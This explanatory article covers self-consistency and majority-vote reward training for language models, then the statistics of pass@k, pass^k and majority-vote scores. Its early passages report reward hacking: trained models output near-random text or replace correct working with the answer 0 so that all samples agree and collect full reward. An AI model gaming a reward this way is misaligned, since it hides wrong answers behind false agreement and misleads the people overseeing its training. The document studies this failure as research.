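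On the third set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the original model's. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question, which earns the full reward because the repeated answers all match. The researchers suggest stopping training before the collapse, which requires a small set of questions with known answers to detect the peak in accuracy.

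In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered 0 both when asked how to prepare a sucrose solution and when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct results, 68.4 g and τ₀/k, but it replaced them with 0 at the end. Every sample did the same, so the model earned the full reward, and its perfect agreement was no evidence that its answers were right. Anyone who read the working would have seen the problem.

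Training can also stall without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems. Agreement rose much faster with a majority-vote reward than with a reward based on true answers, and soon reached its maximum. Accuracy levelled off at about step 125. The arithmetic above predicts this, since the model learns nothing more from a question once all its samples agree.

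The table shows the model's accuracy on three tests before training and after each kind of training. The last column divides the gain from majority votes by the gain from true answers.

| Test | Before | Majority-vote reward | True-answer reward | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |

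The majority vote did relatively better on tests that were already easier for the model, where its most common answer is more often right. The figures for training on true answers are an upper limit, not a fair target, because the researchers used the test's own answers as training labels and the model could memorize them. Combining a more refined vote with less weight on questions that had very few distinct answers raised the AIME score only to 23.5%.

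### Why the most common answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formal argument for why this training makes a model more certain whether or not it is right. Let m be the probability of the most common answer, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update multiplies the probability of every output that ends in that answer by e^(1/β) and rescales the rest. The new probability is

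m′ = m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

Real training steps move only part of the way to this optimum, so the theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every step increases its probability. It concludes that this probability approaches 1 at a geometric rate. The assumptions guarantee only that the probability keeps rising, because it could level off below 1 if the increases shrink quickly. The stated rate also applies to the full update, not to these partial steps.

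This explains how accuracy can rise even if the model learns nothing new. In the earlier ten-question example, if the model always gave its most common answer to each question, average accuracy would rise from 36% to 40%, as it did with voting. Agreement would also rise to 100% on all ten questions, including the six that the model would then always get wrong.

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with majority voting and with four rewards based on the model's confidence, tuning the settings of each. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

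They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding low entropy. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made its existing top answer more likely.

However, in another experiment, training on problems with mostly wrong answers corrected the model's answers to two other problems. A wrong label on one question can therefore accompany an improvement on another, which an argument about a single question can't explain. The researchers had picked two problems that training could already correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

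### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions. A model uses the same parameters for every question, and each training step adds up the updates from all the questions in the batch. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

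The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. Changes that share a direction add up in proportion to their number, while unrelated changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. A batch 100 times larger makes the shared part 100 times larger but the unrelated part only 10 times larger. If right labels share a direction and wrong ones don't, a large batch will push the model mostly in the direction of the right labels.

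Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five Qwen and Llama models. After correcting for noise, they found that the expected update from majority votes pointed the same way as the one from true answers, within the margin of error. They then flipped some of the true-answer rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping 20% based on output length reduced the cosine between the two directions from 1 to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they flipped about 30% by length, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

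They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with each reward. The table shows the percentage-point gains on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Reward | Gain for a single sample | Gain for a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| True answers | 26.2 | 9.9 |

Majority-vote training achieved 90% of the gain from training on true answers when measured on single samples, but only about a quarter of it when measured on a vote of 64 samples. Most of its effect was therefore to make one sample as good as the vote already was, as expected from the formal argument. But training also corrected some wrong votes. Of 66 hard problems on which the original model's vote was wrong, 13 had a correct vote after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on any of them.

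In the same runs, agreement on the training questions started 9 percentage points above single-sample accuracy. The gap stayed at 9 to 10 points when training with true answers but grew to 15 points when training with majority votes, although accuracy was almost the same in both runs for at least the first 15 steps. So majority-vote training can make a model more accurate while making its agreement a less reliable guide to accuracy.

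These results are consistent with the collapses, which came after hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues' runs were much shorter, and over the nine steps they checked, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Answering 0 to every question is also a shared error, so larger batches would not cancel it out. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to fail where many questions involve the same misconception, or where training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate.

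The results also depend on the model. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models got worse results once half were wrong. When majority votes were the only reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained for mathematics, improved without later collapsing.

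Reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards did improve Llama-3.2-3B after Rahman and colleagues trained it to imitate full worked solutions to 43,500 problems. Training on the same problems without the working did not have this effect. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Majority-vote rewards therefore seem to work best on models that already reason fairly well in the subject.

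### How a wrong answer becomes fixed

The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the most common answer stays the same, which may not hold when two answers start almost tied. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, using three models and ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. The models answered with a single letter, and the researchers treated an answer as fixed once its probability reached 95%. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, an answer became fixed on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it on any of them.

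Which answer wins depends heavily on chance. A few lucky votes near the start can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In one illustration with two close leaders, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. In the simplest version of the theory, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds its initial deficit. Smaller training steps reduce that noise and so favour the original leader.

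In a real model, answers share parameters, so making a third answer less likely can also lower the probability of one of the leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured these links and predicted which answers would win before training began. Their predictions had Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

On 113 of the 500 questions, one model's top answer was wrong and its second was right, so an early switch to the second answer can help as well as harm. The trained model will give whichever answer prevails in at least 95% of samples, so someone who sees only that model could not tell whether the original model strongly or only slightly favoured the answer. The experiments did not include written reasoning, so the timing may differ for models that work through a problem first.

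Some researchers have tried to train models towards correct answers that only a minority of samples give at first. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, compare the samples' reasoning and confidence as well as their answers, so a correct minority can beat a larger wrong group under some conditions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They instead reward samples whose intermediate steps consistently point to their own final answer. With this reward, Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% after training on the correct answers.

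Both methods still rely on the model's own outputs, and according to He and colleagues, all such rewards make a model's already likely answers even more likely. They see more promise in outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof, because these don't become less reliable as the model becomes more certain.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Another approach trains the model to recognize which of its answers are likely to be right, without changing the answers. Yax and colleagues did this with ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a LoRA adapter and a small classifier on the model's activations to predict, before the model answered, how likely it was to choose the correct option.

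Researchers tested the predictions on topics left out of training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Training may not account for the whole improvement, because the researchers asked for the first estimate in words and read the second from the models' activations.

The models had learned different things depending on the questions. The table shows how closely Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence matched its accuracy and output consistency.

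| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, confidence was far too high where the model reliably chose a wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled those used in training. The arithmetic topics were all similar, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology could differ greatly from the training topics. To check this, they gave the science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, and confidence now followed consistency instead of accuracy. They found the same pattern when they measured how far each test question was from the nearest training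 questions.

One plausible explanation is that labels teach a model which kinds of question it gets wrong, which helps with similar questions but not with unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar questions, the model would fall back on how strongly it favours one option, because it can use that for any question. The training curves fit this explanation, because the models learned to follow consistency early and accuracy only later.

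A confidence score trained on labelled data can therefore detect some repeated errors, but mainly on questions like those in its training set. On other questions, it may only estimate agreement with less computation, and so miss the same self-consistent errors that agreement misses. Tan and colleagues' classifiers detected many such errors, but developers should test any such classifier on a new subject before relying on it there. Yax and colleagues' models answered without reasoning, and larger or reasoning models might behave differently.

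### Training models to report sampling-based uncertainty

If a trained score often ends up following consistency, a developer could make consistency the target from the start. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state how uncertain its samples would be, so that users would not have to draw them. They sampled several answers to each training question and calculated an entropy from the distances between the answers in an embedding space. Using questions with known answers, they fitted a curve that converts this entropy into a probability of error. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating a number close to that probability.

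For comparison, they trained a second version on correctness, with a reward based on the Brier score. The in-domain questions were trivia and search queries, and GSM8K tested whether the training carried over to math word problems.

| Version | ECE, in-domain | AUROC, in-domain | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
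| Trained on entropy | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The two trained versions ranked answers about equally well, but the one trained on entropy was much better calibrated, especially on GSM8K, where training on correctness did not improve calibration. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that what models learn from labels does not carry over well to unfamiliar questions, though this result comes from one model and one unfamiliar test.

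The low ECE on GSM8K is weak evidence that the confidence score is useful, because a score that never varies can also have a low ECE. The AUROC of 0.67 shows that the score separates correct from incorrect answers only modestly well. The entropy target also misses errors that the model repeats consistently, because it measures only how much the answers vary.

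## What pass@1, pass@k and pass^k compute

Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single samples far more than the accuracy of majority votes over 64 samples, so how large an improvement looks depends on how the score combines samples. For a single question, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k can all be calculated from p, the probability that a sample is correct. The result of a majority vote also depends on which wrong answers the model gives.

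### From one question to a whole test

For one question, pass@1 is simply p. To find pass@k, it is easiest to start with failure. One sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, so k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k samples are right is

pass^k = p^k

If p is 0.9, ten samples almost always include a right answer, but all ten are right only 35% of the time.

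Pass@k and pass^k suit different uses. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes programs. A programmer with good tests can run ten candidate programs and keep one that works, so one success is enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time it comes up.

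The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. An example from Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, shows how much that average can hide. Model A is right half the time on every question. Model B is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. (These are not the two models from the earlier example about bias and variance.)

| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass^10 |
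|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models tie on pass@1, but model A is far better for someone who can recognize a right answer among ten, and model B for someone who needs the same task done correctly ten times in a row.

We therefore can't calculate a test's pass@k from its overall pass@1. We have to apply the formula to each question and then average the results. Putting the overall pass@1 into the formula assumes that every question is equally hard, which is true for model A but not for most real tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the mathematics test MATH. If p were 0.27 on every problem, pass@10 would be 96%. Calculated from each problem's own success rate, it is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of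 the problems.

By contrast, calculating pass^k from the average success rate gives too low a figure. In Yao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2%, since 0.61⁸ is about 0.02. GPT-4o must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

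Newer models' success rates also vary from task to task. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that require several tools, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. Its pass@3 was 87.6% and its pass^3 was 58.8%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, these would have been about 98% and 40%. The difference between the two scores, 28.8 percentage points, is the share of tasks on which Kimi-K3 had both successes and failures.

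Models A and B are the two extremes. For a test with a pass@1 of m, pass@k ranges from m, if the model always or never gets each question right, as with model B, to 1 − (1 − m)^k, if every question has the same p, as with model A. Pass^k ranges from m^k, in model A's case, to m, in model B's. Pass@k is lower when p varies between questions because extra samples hardly help on questions the model already gets right, so its high p on those questions can't make up for the ones it nearly always gets wrong.

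### Estimating the scores from samples

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate these scores from a limited number of samples. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k samples for each question and count the questions with at least one success. Chen and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate can be very noisy. They instead drew 200 samples per question and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

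Suppose that a model gets 3 of 10 samples right and we want pass@5. Imagine choosing five of the ten samples at random. There are 252 possible sets of five. Seven of the samples are wrong, and there are 21 ways to choose five of those seven, so 21 of the 252 sets contain no right answer. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. In general, with c correct samples out of n, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

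where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If there are fewer than k wrong samples, C(n − c, k) is 0 and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Any five samples chosen without regard to their results are independent, so they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)⁵. This is true of each of the 252 sets, so the expected fraction of sets that are all wrong is also (1 − p)⁵.

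Chen and colleagues prove the same thing algebraically. The chance of exactly c right answers is C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c). Multiplying this by C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and using the fact that

C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c)

gives (1 − p)^k times the chance of c right answers among the other n − k samples. Those chances add up to 1, which leaves (1 − p)^k as the average probability of failure.

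The plug-in formula is a shortcut that replaces p with the observed share c/n. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. This amounts to drawing five of the ten samples with replacement, so the same wrong sample can be drawn more than once. The chance of drawing only wrong samples is 0.7⁵ = 0.168 with replacement, compared with 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083 without it.

One set of samples can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. If p is exactly 0.3, pass@5 really is 0.832. The bias appears over many repetitions, because the observed share varies around p and the formula underestimates by more when the share is too low than it overestimates when the share is too high. In the smallest possible example, p is 0.5, so pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw two samples.

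| Correct samples | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

With ten samples instead of two, the plug-in average rises to 0.725. A team could therefore get a better score for the same model just by drawing more samples. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k.

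For pass^k, the unbiased estimator is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of sets of k samples in which all are right. The plug-in formula, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, uses the unbiased estimator for pass@k but the plug-in formula for pass^k. For a task with 16 successes in 20 attempts, the plug-in formula gives a pass^5 of 0.33, and the unbiased estimator gives 0.28. Readers should check which formula each benchmark uses before comparing pass^k scores.

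An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth for any one question. If six of ten samples are right, the estimated pass@5 is 1 because any five of them include a right one, but p could easily be low enough for five new samples to all fail. If none of the ten is right, the estimate is 0 for every k up to 10, even if the model would succeed once in 50 attempts.

### What independence requires

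These formulas assume that the samples for a question are independent. Each sample must come from the same model with the same prompt and settings, and it must start fresh. An agent that can read its earlier failed attempts, or that finds files they left behind, doesn't produce independent samples. In the extreme case, ten copies of one stored output are all right or all wrong, so the probability that at least one is right is p, the same as for a single sample.

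Samples may not look independent when we pool them across different questions. If a model fails on a question that we know nothing about, it is more likely to fail on its next attempt too, because the first failure suggests that the question is hard. Calculating each question's score before averaging accounts for this kind of dependence.

The estimators use only the number of right answers, so they can't show whether samples for the same question are dependent. Five failures followed by five successes give the same estimate as five of each in alternation, although the first pattern could mean that something changed halfway through. Comparing separate sessions, as Bay and Yearick did, is a better check for dependence.

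A more basic mistake is to count unit tests, which are small checks of a program's behavior, as the samples. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluations that set n to the number of unit tests for one program instead of the number of programs. Their paper, *Beyond Pass@k*, has the same main title as Dragoi's but is a different paper. With this mistake, a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1, even though both programs are faulty and both passed 40% of their tests.

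Jiang and colleagues describe this as current practice, but they demonstrate it with simulated agents on their own benchmark, so it isn't clear how common it is. In that simulation, three agents had pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98 with the mistake and 0 to 0.125 after the correction. They call the corrected score "reliability@k" and say it measures whether a single attempt succeeds. But they still compute it with the pass@k formula, so with k = 5 it measures whether at least one of five attempts succeeds. To measure reliability, they would need pass@1 or pass^k.

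### What a majority vote also depends on

The accuracy of a majority vote among k samples, maj@k, depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.4. In one case, all its wrong samples give the same answer. In the other, they are split evenly among six answers, each with probability 0.1. We draw three samples and break ties at random.

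| | One wrong answer | Six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 40% | 40% |
| Pass@3 | 78% | 78% |
| Pass^3 | 6% | 6% |
| Maj@3 | 35% | 47% |
| Vote of very many samples | 0% | 100% |

In both versions, at least two of the three samples are right 35% of the time, which makes the vote right. Exactly one is right another 43% of the time. If there is only one possible wrong answer, the two wrong samples then agree and win the vote. If there are six, the two wrong samples differ five times out of six, which creates a three-way tie. The right answer wins a third of these ties, adding 12 percentage points to the vote's accuracy. So voting is less accurate than a single sample in the first version and more accurate in the second, although p is the same.

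The exact calculation has to cover every way the votes can fall. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives the formula. If there are K possible answers with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the chance that they receive v₁ to v_K of the k votes is

k! / (v₁! × … × v_K!) × p₁^v₁ × … × p_K^v_K

Maj@k is the sum of these chances over all the outcomes in which the correct answer is the most common, plus its share of the ties. The number of outcomes quickly becomes too large to list, so *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses an approximation that counts a vote as right if the correct answer appears at least a fixed number of times. The approximation depends only on p. In the example above, requiring two appearances out of three gives 35% for both versions, which is exact for the first but too low for the second.

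For model B, maj@k is 0.5 for any k, because the model is always right or always wrong on each question. For model A, maj@k could stay at 0.5 or approach 1 as k grows. If model A gives one particular wrong answer the other half of the time, the majority vote is right half the time, however many samples we draw. If its errors are spread over several answers, the right answer almost always wins the vote when we draw many samples.

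*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that voting doesn't work for tasks such as open-ended writing, where every sample is different. Pass@k doesn't have this limitation, since each sample only has to pass or fail.

### Counting the questions a model answers reliably

Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of questions on which p is at least τ, to show how p varies between questions. A model with a Cover@0.8 of 0.3 answers 30% of the questions correctly at least 80% of the time. Model A has a Cover@τ of 1 for every τ up to 0.5, and 0 above that. Model B has a Cover@τ of 0.5 for every τ above 0.

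Unlike agreement, Cover@τ counts only right answers, so it requires an answer key.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. To see this, consider one question. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), and the function is 0 when p is 0. Adding up the slope from 0 to p therefore gives back the function:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ from 0 to p of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

The question contributes at every τ up to its own p and at none above it. Averaged over all the questions, the share that contribute at a given τ is exactly Cover@τ, so

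pass@k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1. When k is 1, every τ has the same weight, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ. As k grows, more of the weight falls near τ = 0.

| k | Weight on τ below 0.1 | Weight on τ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 100 | more than 99.99% | almost none |

Nearly two-thirds of the weight in pass@10 therefore falls on success-rate thresholds below 10%, which test whether the model can answer a question at least occasionally. Whether it can answer a question correctly more than half the time has almost no effect. Model A does so well because its Cover@τ is twice model B's for τ up to 0.5, where 99.9% of the weight lies, and is lower only above 0.5.

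The same steps show that pass^k is an average of Cover@τ with weights kτ^(k−1), which shift towards τ = 1 as k grows. Pass@k and pass^k therefore put more weight on opposite ends of the same curve as k grows. If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's for every τ, its pass@k and pass^k can't be lower. But a model can have a higher score without having a Cover@τ at least as high for every τ. Model A has a higher pass@k than model B for every k above 1, but model B answers more questions reliably.

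As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions with p above 0, however small p is. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the number of questions with a very small p determines how quickly pass@k rises at large k. This matters when predicting pass@k from fewer samples.

Dragoi and colleagues also equate maj@k with Cover@0.5. They define maj@k more strictly than usual, counting a question only if more than half of the samples are right. Even then, the two scores match only for large k. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the question counts towards Cover@0.5, but a majority of three samples will be right only 65% of the time.

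### Why spread can raise pass@k

For a fixed p, the variety of a model's wrong answers doesn't affect pass@k. More varied answers raise the score when they give the model some chance on questions it would otherwise always get wrong.

The simplest example is temperature, which can change pass@10 without changing pass@1. Suppose every question on a test has two possible answers, each a single token. At temperature 1, the model has a p of 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. Pass@1 is 0.5 in both cases, but pass@10 falls from 0.95 to 0.73 because each sample is now less likely to be right on the harder half. At temperature 0, if the software were fully deterministic, the model would always choose its most probable answer and become model B, with a pass@10 of 0.5.

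Chen and colleagues saw this effect in a version of Codex with 679 million parameters. The best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Tuning the temperature for pass@100 may therefore make each individual answer less reliable.

Even random guessing produces this effect. Guessing among four options has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 0.94. The same can happen on questions with numeric answers if few answers are plausible. On one set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, the correct answers took only about 30 different values. Guessing evenly among 30 values would give a pass@100 of 0.97. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1 on these problems with 8,192 samples, but that is weak evidence that it could work them out.

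When a test accepts any number close enough to the target, the spread of a model's estimates directly affects how often it passes. In the bias and variance example, two models estimated a true value of 100, and their estimates had means of 98 and 80. The table covers a test that accepts any answer from 95 to 105, and assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. It also shows what would happen if the models swapped standard deviations.

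| Mean | Standard deviation | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.93 | almost 1 |
| 80 | 15 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

A wider spread raises pass@10 from 0 to 0.69 for the model centred on 80, but it lowers both scores for the model centred on 98. So a high pass@10 can come from a model whose answers are close to the target or from one whose answers vary widely enough to hit it.

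A user who doesn't know the true value can't fully benefit from that 0.95. The best simple option is to average the ten estimates. For the model with a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 15, the average falls within the accepted range about 67% of the time.

### Finding the right answer among the samples

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k samples. They also tried choosing a sample without the tests. A version of Codex trained on standalone functions wrote 100 programs for each problem, and 77.5% of the problems had at least one program that worked. Choosing the program with the highest average token probability solved 44.5% of the problems, not much more than the 37.7% that the model solved with one sample.

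The gap was even wider in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). *Large Language Monkeys* calls pass@k *coverage* and treats picking out a right answer as a separate problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of 128 MATH problems rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best of the paper's methods for choosing a final answer, which included majority voting, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra samples mostly added right answers that were too rare to win a vote.

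The gap can be smaller for models that are right more often. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 samples per question from three models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one sample was right in 43% of cases, so even always picking a right sample when there was one would have left more than half of the errors.

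A system can achieve its pass@k score in practice if a perfect verifier picks out a correct attempt whenever there is one. Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to fix real software bugs and raised its success rate from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. In that experiment, the tests that graded the fixes also identified the ones that worked. A developer with a new bug may not have tests that can identify a working fix as reliably.

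Iyengar works out what happens with an imperfect verifier. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability r and a wrong one with probability f, and the user picks at random among the accepted samples. A single sample is right and accepted with probability a = rp, and wrong and accepted with probability b = f(1 − p). With k samples, the user ends up with a right answer with probability

a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^k]

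The first part is the share of accepted answers that are right, and drawing more samples doesn't change it. The second part is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the k answers, which approaches 1 as k grows. The table uses a question with p = 0.1 and a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Samples | Pass@k | Success with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
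| 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.69 |

The verifier accepts only one wrong answer in 20, but wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones, so they still make up 31% of those accepted. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that drawing more samples can make up for a verifier that rejects some right answers, but not for one that accepts wrong answers. A verifier that accepts everything has r and f equal to 1, and the formula then gives p for any k, so an answer chosen at random from 100 samples is no more likely to be right than a single sample.

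Real verifiers can accept far more than 5% of wrong answers. Iyengar compared the original tests for Chen and colleagues' programming problems with a more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Language models used as judges have a similar problem. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 questions were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, so asking more judges would not have exposed those errors.

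### Why the gap from pass@1 is not a confidence score

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) interpret the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a model can produce correct solutions but doesn't do so consistently. They add that the gap neither predicts nor limits what further training could achieve. Their interpretation makes sense for tasks such as writing a long program, which a model is unlikely to complete by luck. It fails on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing produces a gap of 0.69 between pass@1 and pass@10.

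A small gap is just as ambiguous. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages. On one group of 18 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had no gap between pass@3 and pass^3 because it failed all three attempts at every task. A model that succeeded on every attempt would also have had no gap.

With two samples, the reason is visible in the formula. For a single question,

pass@2 − pass@1 = 1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

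This is the variance of correctness from the theory section, which is symmetrical around p = 0.5. For larger k the gap is no longer symmetrical, but it is still 0 when the model always succeeds or always fails. Pass@k distinguishes these two cases only because someone has already marked the samples against an answer key. A user can't calculate pass@k for a new question that has no key, and a high pass@k on earlier questions means only that the samples will probably include a right answer.

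## How precisely pass@k can be estimated

Even an unbiased estimate can differ from the true score in a single experiment. The sampled outputs may happen to be better or worse than is typical for the model, and the test may happen to contain unusually easy or hard questions.

### Luck in sampling and the choice of questions

Suppose a test has M questions and the model answers each one n times. Let v be the variance of p across all the questions the test could have included, and let q be the average of p(1 − p). Milletarì and Kundu show that the measured pass@1 has a variance of

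v/M + q/(nM)

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from randomness in the sampled outputs. Taking more samples per question shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both.

Models A and B from the previous section are the two extremes. Model A has the same p on every question, so v is 0. Model B always succeeds or always fails on a given question, so q is 0. The table shows the standard error of pass@1 on a test of 100 questions.

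| | 1 sample each | 10 samples each | 100 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With one sample per question, the standard error depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is the same for both models. Extra samples make model A's score ten times more precise but don't improve the precision of model B's.

This is the error in predicting a model's performance on new questions of the same kind. If we only want to know how well model B does on these 100 questions, one sample per question gives the exact score. An error bar therefore means little unless the researchers say which of the two errors it covers.

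A common mistake is to count repeated attempts at a task as extra tasks, which makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025. More attempts per task would keep shrinking the incorrect figure, but the correct one can't be expected to fall below about 0.065 with 20 tasks like these.

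The formula also assumes that the questions are independent random draws from a larger population. Benchmark designers often choose questions deliberately, and making more attempts at each question does not correct an unrepresentative selection.

### How large each error is in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both errors using results from over 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, success probabilities roughly followed a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters. In Wang's version, most questions have a p near 0 or 1, and v and q are equal. Half the variance of a one-sample score then comes from the choice of questions, so even unlimited samples per question would reduce its standard error by only 29%.

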